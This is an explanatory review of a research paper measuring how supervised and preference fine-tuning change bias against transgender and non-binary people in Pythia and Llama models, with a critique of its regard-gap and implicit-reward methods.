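# "The Root Shapes the Fruit": Ovalle et al. on bias against transgender and non-binary people in aligned language models

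## What does the paper ask, and which models did it test?

*The Root Shapes the Fruit*, by Anaelia Ovalle, Krunoslav Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues, is a paper about bias against transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse (TGNB) people in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The authors posted it in November 2024 and published it in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

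The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it absorbs the prejudices in that writing. Developers then train it further on chosen examples and human judgements to make it helpful and harmless, a stage researchers call alignment. Ovalle and colleagues asked whether a model's existing bias against transgender and non-binary (TGNB) people can grow even when developers tune it to be helpful and harmless, and how the tuning encodes that bias. To answer the first question, they had models continue sentences about people and classified the results. To answer the second, they examined the models' implicit reward, a measure of how much more likely the tuning has made a given response.

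This kind of growth in bias would be easy to miss because, by the authors' count, the developers of leading chatbots who test for gender bias mostly compare men with women.

### From base model to preference fine-tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next word from the words before it. If a user types a question, a base model may answer it or produce more questions, because lists of questions are also common in writing.

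Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, usually instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to imitate those responses. The texts include no bad responses, so this stage doesn't teach the model which responses to avoid.

Preference fine-tuning adds the missing contrast by training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. Developers use these pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to score responses by how much people would prefer them. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival method, describes RLHF as slow, largely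 because the model has to keep generating text, and as unstable in practice.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses no reward model and no newly generated responses. It trains the language model directly on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one. Under certain conditions, this produces the same final model as RLHF. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* covers only DPO. Ovalle and colleagues trained no reward model and tested no model made with RLHF, which they left to future work.

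A model trained only to satisfy preferences can lose other qualities, such as grammatical writing. Both methods therefore penalise the new model for straying from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of an earlier model, normally the one from which preference fine-tuning starts. DPO also uses the reference model to measure progress. It calculates how much likelier the preferred response has become than it was under the reference model, and compares that with the same figure for the rejected response. A setting called beta controls the strength of the penalty, and a larger beta keeps the new model closer to the reference model.

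The reference model matters for the paper's first question because its leanings can persist even when training pushes the other way. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the rest prefer B, and beta is 0.1, as in all the DPO models that Ovalle and colleagues tested. A result proved by Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that an ideally trained DPO model then multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by about 58. But if the reference model was a hundred times as likely to produce B as A, the trained model is still about 1.7 times as likely to produce B. Real training does not reach this ideal, so the example shows how the effect can arise but does not estimate its size.

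A beta of 0.1 does not look especially strict, though Ovalle and colleagues call it "strict" and find it striking that some models' texts changed so much under it. It left the models a good deal of room to change, in either direction. At a stricter 0.5, the 60–40 split in the example would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.25. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained the models, used 0.1 because it worked best in most settings, as DPO's inventors had also found.

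### Where the question came from

The phrase "gender-exclusive harms" in the paper's subtitle goes back to a survey Ovalle worked on three years earlier. In that survey, *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) argued that most research on gender bias in language software had treated gender as a choice between man and woman, and that doing so is itself harmful. They named two main harms. Misgendering is addressing or describing someone with a gendered word that does not match their gender. Erasure is invalidating or obscuring non-binary identities, for instance when a program uses first names to sort every user into "male" or "female".

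Dev and colleagues surveyed non-binary people who knew something about AI to learn which harms mattered to them. Respondents tried public demonstrations of three language tasks: picking out names in a text, working out which person a pronoun refers to, and machine translation. They then answered open, non-leading questions about what could go wrong. For each task, more than 84% could see an undesirable outcome for non-binary people, and misgendering came up in all three. Respondents judged the harms of machine translation the most severe. When asked about language software more broadly, some expected grading tools to mark singular "they" as an error, and some feared that insurers' systems would refuse claims over a supposed mismatch between a diagnosis and a patient's gender.

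Only 19 people answered the survey. All but two were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most lived in the United States. Dev and colleagues acknowledged this and presented the survey mainly as a test of its design. It is good evidence that informed people who could suffer these harms think of them, but it doesn't reliably show how common the harms are.

The more useful part of the 2021 work for the later paper is probably its account of where the bias starts. Respondents pointed out that text scraped from the internet mentions non-binary people rarely and often negatively, and that developers may discard the few mentions as outliers. Dev and colleagues added a feedback loop in which software learns from text that leaves non-binary people out, people take its output as a guide to the world and write accordingly, and the next generation of software learns from what they wrote.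 If this account is right, a model is biased before any fine-tuning begins.

Two years later Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*, found such harms in the output of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, three models without preference tuning. They did not test aligned models, the kind the public uses. Ovalle turned to these models almost at once. According to their CV, Ovalle was a doctoral student at the University of California, Los Angeles until August 2024 and spent August to December 2023 as an intern at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, working on biases in training from human preferences. The published paper lists them as a researcher at FAIR.

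### The sixteen models

Ovalle and colleagues tested existing models, starting with four base models from two families, Pythia and Llama. Pythia is a set of open models that researchers built to study how language models change with training and size. The paper uses the versions with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Llama comes from Meta, and the paper uses the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The fine-tuned versions came from Archangel, a public suite from Contextual AI. Ethayarajh, in *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, announced it as 56 models, one for each combination of seven sizes and eight training methods, and offered it to researchers for this sort of comparison.

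Each of the four base models appears in the paper in four versions.

| Version | Training after the base stage | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | None |
| SFT | Imitation of preferred responses | None |
| DPO alone | DPO on preference pairs | The base model |
| SFT+DPO | Imitation, then DPO on preference pairs | The SFT model |

The fine-tuning data came from three English-language collections. HH-RLHF contains conversations that the AI company Anthropic gathered to train for helpfulness and harmlessness. SHP, short for Stanford Human Preferences, draws on Reddit discussions. OASST1 comes from OpenAssistant, an open project that collected conversations between users and an assistant. Contextual AI lists all three on its pages for *archangel_dpo_llama13b*, a DPO model, and *archangel_sft_llama7b*, an SFT model. For SFT, Ethayarajh and colleagues used some of the preferred responses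 from these collections.

The SFT and DPO models learned from largely the same text, so they differ mainly in how they learned from it. Comparing a base model with its SFT version shows the effect of imitation. Comparing the base model with its DPO-only version shows the effect of preference fine-tuning without imitation first, and comparing SFT with SFT+DPO shows what preference fine-tuning adds after imitation. A researcher who had only a base model and a finished chatbot could see the total change but couldn't assign it to a stage. Testing four base models also allows a check on whether a pattern holds across model sizes and families.

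The grid cannot show whether a difference between DPO alone and SFT+DPO comes from the starting model or from the reference model, which keeps training from drifting too far, because the same model fills both roles each time. There is also only one released model for each combination, so these sixteen models can't show how much the results would vary if Contextual AI repeated the training with a different random seed. Every fine-tuned model learned from the same three datasets, so the design gives little evidence about the effects of other preference data.

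Models trained with DPO alone also behave oddly. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that they tend to ramble and invent whole conversations, with responses far longer than those of models that had SFT first. DPO alone is useful as an experimental condition, but SFT+DPO models more closely resemble a working chatbot.

### How many models, and which Llama?

The November 2024 version of the paper gives the number of models as 12, and the published version gives 16. No models were added between the two, since the first version already contains the table with all 16 rows. The smaller figure may count only the models that had some fine-tuning, or it may count four base models at three stages (base, SFT and DPO) and treat the two kinds of DPO as one. The abstract of *The Root Shapes the Fruit* for the 2024 NeurIPS conference is harder to reconcile with the table, because it describes 12 models "aligned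 with" DPO and only eight of the 16 went through DPO.

The Llama models tested were Llama 1, as the figures in the published paper label them. The reference list mistakenly cites Meta's paper on Llama 2, a later generation. Contextual AI's model cards, the short descriptions that accompany the downloads, name the family only as "llama13b" or "llama7b", without giving the generation. But Ethayarajh and colleagues, who trained the models and wanted a 30-billion-parameter version for their own comparisons, write, "Llama-2 lacks a 30B model, hence our use of Llama".

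On the hosting site Hugging Face, Contextual AI tags its DPO version of Llama 13B with both "dpo" and "rlhf". The second tag can mislead, because RLHF is used loosely there to mean any training on human preferences. None of the sixteen models is an RLHF model in the narrower sense, which requires training with a reward model and freshly generated responses.

All the models tested were small and old by the time the paper appeared. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* dates the training of the first Llama to between December 2022 and February 2023 and lists sizes up to 65 billion parameters, so the paper's larger Llama is the second smallest of four. Contextual AI uploaded the suite's DPO version of Llama 13B on 25 November 2023, in the middle of Ovalle's internship at Meta. The suite was a year old when the paper came out, and Meta had by then moved on to Llama 3.

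The first question is about models tuned to be helpful and harmless, so it matters most if the tuning worked. Ethayarajh and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with the ones SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the preference stage brought virtually no gain over SFT alone. Three of the four base models that Ovalle et al. tested are in that range. The fourth, Llama 13B, is the only one for which DPO after SFT produced responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the targets. This makes it the fairest test of whether bias can grow in a model that alignment has otherwise improved.

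## Does preference tuning make text about transgender and non-binary people more negative?

In Llama 13B, text about transgender and non-binary (TGNB) people became more negative, but most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference tuning. In the base model, the share of texts that a classifier judged negative was about 4 percentage points higher for TGNB subjects than for men, women, boys and girls. After SFT and preference tuning with DPO, it was 13 points higher. Two of the other three base models showed smaller rises, and one showed none.

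### The prompts and the classifier

Each model continued sentences that disclose someone's gender, such as "Alex came out as genderfluid". The sentences come from TANGO, a dataset that Ovalle and colleagues released with *I'm fully who I am* in 2023. For the new experiment, they combined 100 names, 50 gender identities and 18 phrasings into 90,000 prompts. They sampled five continuations of each prompt, up to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

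To build TANGO, the 2023 team collected 500 profiles from the Nonbinary Wiki and kept the 289 suitable ones. From these they took the identity labels and the wording contributors had used to introduce each person's gender. Combining these with 1,520 names from the site gave 1.4 million possible prompts. The team first tried to use people's own statements about themselves, but stopped because a shortened quotation could misrepresent someone's gender. The phrasings therefore reflect how a TGNB-oriented community writes about those of its members who have wiki pages, such as musicians, actors and activists.

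In 2023 Ovalle and colleagues scored the continuations with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how rude or disrespectful a text is. Across GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, it labelled 6% of texts about transgender and non-binary people toxic, compared with 2% of texts about men and women. The rate was 16% for "genderfluid" and 0.5% for "man", but the rate for "woman" (4%) was slightly higher than for "transgender" and "nonbinary" (3% each).

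TANGO has a separate set of prompts that test for misgendering. GPT-2 used the right pronoun 82% of the time for "he" and "she", 46% for singular "they" and 10% for newer pronouns such as "xe". The 2023 team also tested one aligned model, ChatGPT, which scored 96%, 95% and 74%. They could not explain why it did so much better. They did not give ChatGPT the disclosure prompts, which the later experiment used.

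That experiment measured regard instead of toxicity. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced regard in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* because the mood of a sentence is a poor guide to how it portrays someone. For example, "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but portrays XYZ favorably. Their classifier labels a text's portrayal of its subject as positive, neutral or negative.

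Before calculating the results, Ovalle and colleagues removed continuations that mostly repeated the prompt. They divided the number of words the prompt and continuation shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and dropped any continuation that scored 0.4 or more. A long continuation will rarely score that high, even if it contains the whole prompt, so the filter mainly removes short or repetitive ones.

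### The regard gap at each stage

The regard gap is the percentage of texts about TGNB people that show negative regard, minus the percentage of texts about men, women, boys and girls that do. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly one percentage point either side of each figure.

| Base model | Base | SFT | DPO alone | SFT+DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.73 | 14.58 | 10.90 | 14.73 |
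| Pythia 6.9B | 11.34 | 12.53 | 7.98 | 15.51 |
| Llama 7B | 7.02 | 10.16 | 6.84 | 13.59 |
| Llama 13B | 3.86 | 12.28 | 9.48 | 13.06 |

Subtracting one column from another gives the contribution of each stage, in percentage points.

| Base model | Added by SFT | Added by DPO after SFT | Total | Added by DPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.00 | −3.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +1.19 | +2.98 | +4.17 | −3.36 |
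| Llama 7B | +3.14 | +3.43 | +6.57 | −0.18 |
| Llama 13B | +8.42 | +0.78 | +9.20 | +5.62 |

SFT accounts for 92% of the total rise in Llama 13B, 48% in Llama 7B and 29% in Pythia 6.9B. Some of the smaller increases could be chance, including the 0.78 points that DPO added in Llama 13B and the 1.19 that SFT added in Pythia 6.9B. The clear increases are those from SFT in the two Llamas, and from DPO after SFT in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 7B. Preference tuning therefore widened the gap in two of the four models, but in Llama 13B, where the gap grew most, SFT's training on preferred responses accounted for nearly all of the increase.

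Ovalle and colleagues write that DPO alone significantly reduced the gap in three of the four models. Their table supports this for only two, both Pythia models. In Llama 7B the gap fell from 7.02 to 6.84, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. In Llama 13B the gap more than doubled. They may have counted Llama 13B because it also differs significantly from its base model, without noticing that the gap had grown.

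The base models' gaps ranged from 3.86 to 14.73, but after SFT and DPO all four lay between 13.06 and 15.51. The smaller the gap at the start, the more it grew. The paper's title suggests that a tuned model's bias grows out of its base model's, and the abstract describes amplification, but if tuning multiplied existing bias, we would expect the larger gaps to grow more. It seems more likely that the shared training data pulled all four models towards a similar level, though four models are too few to settle this.

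### Stories of rejection and hardship

Ovalle and colleagues also compared the texts the models generated before and after tuning. In one prompt, a person called Gentle "is living as an out and proud bigender person". The base version of Llama 13B described Gentle's transition as slow but important, while the DPO version described Gentle as living a lie and afraid of being fired. The classifier's probability of negative regard rose from 5% for the base text to over 90% for the DPO text.

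Many of the changed texts dealt with rejection, hardship or sex. According to the paper, 25% of Pythia 2.8B's sampled texts turned towards hardship after DPO, compared with 18% for Llama 7B, 17% for Pythia 6.9B and 13% for Llama 13B. The sample came from the most extreme shifts, in which the probability of negative regard rose by at least 75 percentage points. The percentages therefore describe only the worst changes, and we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary user would see such a story. A higher percentage also didn't mean a larger increase in the regard gap, since Pythia 2.8B's gap did not grow and Llama 13B's grew most.

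It is also debatable whether every such story is biased. "Living a lie" suggests that Gentle's gender is false, but a sympathetic novelist might also write about fear of dismissal. By the original definition of regard, a text can describe misfortune while presenting the person well. Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) gives the example of a sentence in which a man assaults a bride, which a classifier scored 0.98 out of 1 for toxicity although the bride is the victim. The objection to the TANGO stories is stronger when they are taken together. A model that regularly follows a neutral disclosure with fear and rejection presents TGNB lives as a source of trouble, even if each story is sympathetic.

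The phrasing of the prompt probably matters too. Ovalle and colleagues found more negative regard after "came out as" and similar phrasings than after "is", and say this echoes the 2023 results. But in 2023, they found that 16 of 17 such phrasings made texts about TGNB people significantly less toxic than "is" did. Both findings can be true, because "came out as" invites a story about how other people reacted, and a story about a hostile family can contain a lot of misfortune without any insults.

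### Could the preference data explain the rise?

To look for a cause, Ovalle and colleagues searched the three preference datasets for "transgender", "non binary", "gender queer", "transman" and "transwoman". They found 1,043 examples in SHP, 250 in HH-RLHF and 12 in OASST1. The SHP examples included arguments about transgender athletes from a Reddit forum devoted to contentious topics. OASST1 had discussions of transgender healthcare. Some HH-RLHF examples contained insults, sexual material and expressions of disgust, which are there to teach a model to refuse.

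These counts are probably too low. If the search matched the listed spellings exactly, it missed "nonbinary" and "genderqueer", the two most common labels in the profiles used to build TANGO, as well as "genderfluid" and "trans" on its own.

Ovalle and colleagues suggest that SFT may teach the model to reproduce harmful content in the preference data. A chosen response may be merely the less bad of the two, and SFT trains the model on it without the rejected one for contrast. A later round of DPO might then strengthen what the model learned. The researchers did not test this, and say that separating the effects of the preference data from those of existing bias was beyond the scope of the paper.

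The explanation fits the two Llama models best, since SFT clearly widened their gaps. Other results fit it less well. Pythia 2.8B was trained to imitate the same kind of responses, but its gap did not change. In Pythia 6.9B, most of the rise came from DPO. DPO alone added 5.62 points to Llama 13B's gap, even though that training included the rejected responses throughout and involved no SFT. Something in the data may well be responsible, but imitation without contrast can't fully explain the results.

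### How far can we trust the measures?

The regard gap compares an average over 46 TGNB identities with an average over only four words, "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". A few identities that draw especially negative texts could account for much of the gap, and the confidence intervals do not show how the gap would change with a different list of words.

Most readers would take "Alex came out as a woman" to mean that Alex is transgender, which they wouldn't infer from "Alex is a woman." Some of the supposedly binary texts may therefore be about trans people, which would tend to make the measured gap too small.

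A more basic worry is whether the regard classifier suits these texts. Sheng and colleagues trained the original on 212 sentences about women and men, Black and White people, and gay and straight people, but none about a TGNB person. The best version was right about 78–79% of the time on texts of one sentence at most, whereas the TANGO continuations could run to 200 tokens. In *BOLD* (2021), an earlier test of bias in generated text, Jwala Dhamala (later a co-author of the TANGO paper) and colleagues used the classifier only for women and men and for two racial groups, because its training had covered so few groups. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) replaces it, on the grounds that a classifier trained on template sentences is hard to apply to realistic text.

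A group's name may also affect a classifier's score, regardless of what the text says about the group. The evidence for this is much stronger for toxicity classifiers than for regard classifiers. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that in August 2017, Perspective gave "I am a woman" twice the toxicity score of "I am a man". Its makers blamed the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early version of Perspective with a later one. The early version overestimated the toxicity of harmless sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" and, to a lesser extent, "transgender". The later version reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

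Recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) re-tested hate-speech detectors on text from language models. One detector, Perspective, flagged 595 texts about gay people as hateful, but 508 of them were not hateful. One of the harmless texts that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome". The original HateBench study had not found this pattern.

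Using a language model as the judge may not help much. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested five models on tweets in which non-binary people had used reclaimed slurs. When the text suggested that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, no model scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. But slurs are harder to judge than most TANGO continuations.

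In the 2023 toxicity results, the figure for "genderfluid" was much higher than those for "woman" and "man". Some of that difference may come from the word itself, but I would still not dismiss it. In a small check, the 2023 team took 20 texts about transgender people that Perspective had flagged as toxic, and authors of the same gender agreed that 19 were. The team had also removed the prompt before scoring, so the identity word could affect the score only if the model repeated it. However, the check covered only texts about "transgender" people, and nobody has done the same for "genderfluid".

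The change in the regard gap between stages is more trustworthy than the gap's size at any one stage. If the regard classifier lowers scores by a fixed amount because of identity words, this would inflate the gap equally before and after tuning and wouldn't affect the measured rise. That amount also couldn't be much larger than 3.86 points, the gap measured for Llama 13B before tuning, unless that model was actually biased in favour of TGNB people.

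The classifier's error may differ between base and tuned models, however. Tuned models tend to stay on topic better than base models. If they repeated the identity word more often, or wrote more about the person's gender, the classifier's error could grow.

Differences in text length could also matter. When Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-2 continue sentences about women and men, the texts about women were 1.07 times as toxic as those about men after 10 tokens and about 1.4 times as toxic after 50. Regard changed more slowly. Changing the temperature, which controls how predictable the model's word choices are, could even reverse which gender had the more toxic texts. The nine-point rise in Llama 13B seems too large to attribute to such effects without evidence, but they could plausibly explain the smaller changes in the table.

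### Later studies of training stages

Two later studies also tracked bias across training stages, though neither measured bias against TGNB people. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B themselves and measured its bias against African Americans. They gave the model a tweet in African American English or standard American English and calculated how likely it was to describe the writer with each trait on a list. This measures covert bias, since the prompt never mentions race. To measure overt bias, they named the racial group instead.

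Barnhart and colleagues tried DPO and two other preference methods, and none of them changed the covert bias much. They also ran DPO on HH-RLHF with and without SFT first. In the overt test of traits, DPO shifted the model's associations by an average of 0.365 on a logarithmic scale without SFT, but by only 0.032 with it. They conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases, making them harder for later training to change in either direction.

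The TANGO results match this in two of four models. In Pythia 2.8B and Llama 13B, DPO moved the regard gap far less after SFT than without it. In Pythia 6.9B, DPO moved the gap about equally with and without SFT, and in Llama 7B it had a large effect only after SFT. Differences in training could explain why the studies only partly agree. Barnhart and colleagues used general instruction data for SFT, whereas SFT for the Archangel models used preferred responses from the preference datasets. Barnhart and colleagues also trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and they acknowledge that full training might change biases more.

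Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, used a much newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers have released its training data and a copy of the model from each stage. They compared the base model with the versions after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The models wrote 19,200 stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompt gave the person's gender for half the stories and left it to the model for the other half.

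When the prompt gave no gender, tuning made the model more likely to write about a woman. The odds were 2.31 times those of the base model after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after the last stage. SFT produced the largest change, as in Llama 13B. Gadhia and colleagues cite a similar result from Bhatia and colleagues (2026), who found that SFT causes the main shifts in the values a model expresses and preference tuning adds comparatively little.

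Gadhia and colleagues also searched the SFT data for a cause of the shift towards women, but neither of their counts explains it. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. This is a reason for caution about the search of the preference data for TGNB terms, since how often a group appears in the tuning data may be a poor guide to how tuning changes text about that group.

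Regard fell after tuning for both men and women, but more for men. Part of the fall may come from the prompts, because the tuned models were instructed to cover the person's challenges, while the base model only had an opening to continue. Gadhia and colleagues treated gender as male or female throughout, to match the US labour statistics they compared the stories with, so it is still unknown whether tuning widened the gap for TGNB people in OLMo 3.

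## Does the training signal itself favour stigmatising statements?

For each of the eight DPO models, Ovalle and colleagues compared stigmatising sentences about TGNB groups with the same sentences about cisgender people, whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth. The implicit reward, which measures how far DPO changed a sentence's probability, was higher for the TGNB version in 50.74% to 91.53% of pairs, depending on the model. This evidence of a biased training signal is limited because a model may still be unlikely to write a sentence with a higher implicit reward, and because the experiment had no neutral or favourable sentences for comparison.

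### From the DPO loss to the implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the aim of RLHF, which is to find a model that earns high rewards without straying far from the reference model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability of that response under the reference model. The ideal model π then has a known form:

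π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal model's probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each scaled up or down according to the reward. Beta (β) is the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it is a sum over every possible response.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the equation to express the reward in terms of the model:

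r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. That leaves a loss that a computer can minimise directly, for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l:

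loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains more probability, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one does. Each of the two β log terms plays the part that a reward model's score plays in RLHF, which is why Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. Ovalle and colleagues leave out β, which changes the size of the rewards but not their order:

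implicit reward = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Strictly, the training signal in DPO is the set of human preferences, and the implicit reward is what the model learned from them. Researchers can calculate this reward for any sentence, including one that no annotator saw. A high implicit reward for a stigmatising sentence therefore doesn't mean that anyone preferred it.

### Sentences from a survey of LGBTQ+ people

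The test sentences came from *WinoQueer*, a dataset that Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) built from an online survey. They asked 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, defining harm broadly, from emotional discomfort to violence and lost jobs. About 25% of respondents described themselves as non-binary and 20% as transgender, and they could choose more than one label.

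Felkner and colleagues read all the answers and drew 182 stigmatising claims from them, for example that trans people are predatory or are faking their identity. They combined these claims with 11 sentence templates, 60 names, three sets of pronouns and nine identity groups. They then paired each resulting sentence with a copy in which a word such as "cisgender" or "straight" replaced the identity word, which gave 45,540 pairs.

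Ovalle and colleagues used 15,600 sentence pairs, in which the stigmatised group was "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer" or "lgbtq" and the comparison group was "cis" or "cisgender". They calculated the implicit reward of both sentences in each pair. The selection rate is the share of pairs in which the TGNB sentence scored higher. They also sorted the stigmatising claims into eight themes but describe only seven.

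### What it takes to be selected

Some invented figures show what the selection rate measures. Log-probabilities are negative, and a figure closer to zero means a likelier sentence.

| | Sentence about a TGNB group | Same sentence about cisgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −36 |
| Log-probability under the DPO model | −40 | −37 |
| Implicit reward | +2 | −1 |

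The reference model is about 400 times as likely to produce the sentence about cisgender people as the TGNB sentence. In the DPO model the ratio is about 20. The TGNB sentence therefore has the higher implicit reward and counts as selected, even though the DPO model is still less likely to produce it.

A sentence can be selected even if DPO has made it less likely. If training lowered the log-probability of the TGNB sentence by 1 and that of the cisgender sentence by 3, the rewards would be −1 and −3, and the TGNB sentence would again be selected. The selection rate could also be near 50% for a badly biased model, if the reference model strongly favoured the TGNB sentence in every pair and DPO changed the log-probabilities of both sentences by similar amounts.

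A high selection rate is still a bad sign, because it means that preference tuning shifted the balance towards stigmatising sentences about TGNB people, and enough of a shift would eventually show in what the model writes. But the rate doesn't measure how large the shifts were, because a tiny difference in reward counts as much as a huge one.

### How strong are the results?

If the 15,600 pairs were independent, an unbiased model's rate would usually fall within about 0.8 percentage points of 50%. The true margin is wider, because the same few claims recur with different names and templates. Of the eight models, the one with the lowest rate (50.74%) therefore shows no clear preference either way, while the one with the highest (91.53%) shows a very strong preference.

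Ovalle and colleagues also tested whether the rewards followed the leanings of the reference model, as the paper's title would suggest. The correlations ran from −0.37 to 0.21, so the reference model accounts for at most about 14% (0.37²) of the variation in the rewards. The negative correlations are hard to interpret because the reward formula subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which in itself tends to lower the reward for sentences that were already likely.

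A DPO model's implicit reward measures only what tuning changed, so the model can keep nearly all of its reference model's bias while the reward shows none. Weak correlations therefore do not show that the reference model is unimportant, and the implicit reward is a poor tool for detecting whether bias persists through tuning.

### The two experiments point in different directions

In both Pythia models and in Llama 7B, SFT+DPO had a lower selection rate than DPO alone but a larger regard gap. Ovalle and colleagues write that the selection rates agree with the regard results, but their tables show this only for Llama 13B, where both figures were higher after SFT+DPO.

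Even that agreement is doubtful, because the two measures cover different parts of training. An SFT+DPO model's regard gap reflects all of its training, while its selection rate reflects only the DPO stage, because the reference model is the SFT model. It would be fairer to compare the selection rate with the change in the regard gap that DPO produced.

The regard gap and the selection rate point in opposite directions in all four models when DPO after SFT is compared with DPO alone. In the Pythia models and Llama 7B, DPO raised the regard gap more after SFT than alone, but the selection rate was lower. In Llama 13B, DPO raised the gap less after SFT, but the selection rate was higher. DPO alone also narrowed the regard gap in both Pythia models, although stigmatising sentences about TGNB people were selected in more than half of the comparisons there too.

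Four models are too few to conclude that the two measures are opposed. They need not be correlated, because one is based on stories that a model writes after a neutral disclosure of gender, and the other on hostile sentences that it might never write. But the selection rates can't explain the regard results, and explaining those results was the reason for looking inside the models.

### Missing comparisons

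The most serious gap is the lack of neutral or favourable sentences. If DPO had simply made the word "transgender" more likely than "cisgender" in every context, the TGNB version would be selected whether the sentence insulted people or praised them. The selection rate would then reflect the word's higher probability rather than a preference for stigmatising statements.

Familiar wording could plausibly explain part of the preference for stigmatising sentences about TGNB people. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that separately trained reward models overvalue common words, and "transgender" is much more common than "cisgender". Many of the cisgender sentences are also odd. For example, hardly anyone accuses cisgender people of faking their identity, so a model that has learned to favour familiar statements might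 favour the TGNB version without any added hostility. Running the same test on sentences such as "transgender people are good neighbours" would show how much of the selection rate is due to stigma.

The paper also gives no equivalent score for the base models. A base model has no reference model, so it has no implicit reward, but Felkner and colleagues' own score would have worked. It adds up the log-probabilities of the words that the two sentences share, each predicted from the words before it, and counts how often the stigmatising version scores higher. The identity word affects the score only by changing the probabilities of later words. Calculating this score for all 16 models would have shown whether tuning made them more likely to favour the stigmatising version, and at which stage.

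Without such a baseline, 91.53% is hard to judge, because language models with no preference tuning vary widely in how much they favour stigmatising sentences. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a German translation of the sentences and reports anti-trans scores from 11.8% for GPT-2 to 96.2% for BLOOM-560m. In *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a large Dutch version of GPT-2 scored 96.80% for transgender identities and 90.14% for non-binary ones. These scores aren't directly comparable with the selection rate, because they measure likelihood and it measures change, but they show that a model can strongly favour such sentences before preference tuning.

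The choice of groups also makes the result harder to interpret. Felkner and colleagues treated "LGBTQ" and "queer" as covering both sexuality and gender, and paired them with "straight" and "heterosexual" as well as "cisgender". Ovalle and colleagues kept only the cisgender comparisons and counted both terms as gender groups. Many queer people are cisgender, so some of the stigma in these pairs is aimed at sexuality. Separate selection rates for "transgender" and "nonbinary" would be more informative.

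### Do implicit rewards carry over to new sentences?

The WinoQueer sentences are very different from the conversations and Reddit posts that the models were tuned on, so the selection rates depend on how implicit rewards behave outside their training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared implicit rewards with separately trained reward models at telling preferred from rejected answers. The two did equally well on data like the training data. On other data, the separate reward models did better in more than 90% of comparisons, though the implicit rewards were only 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

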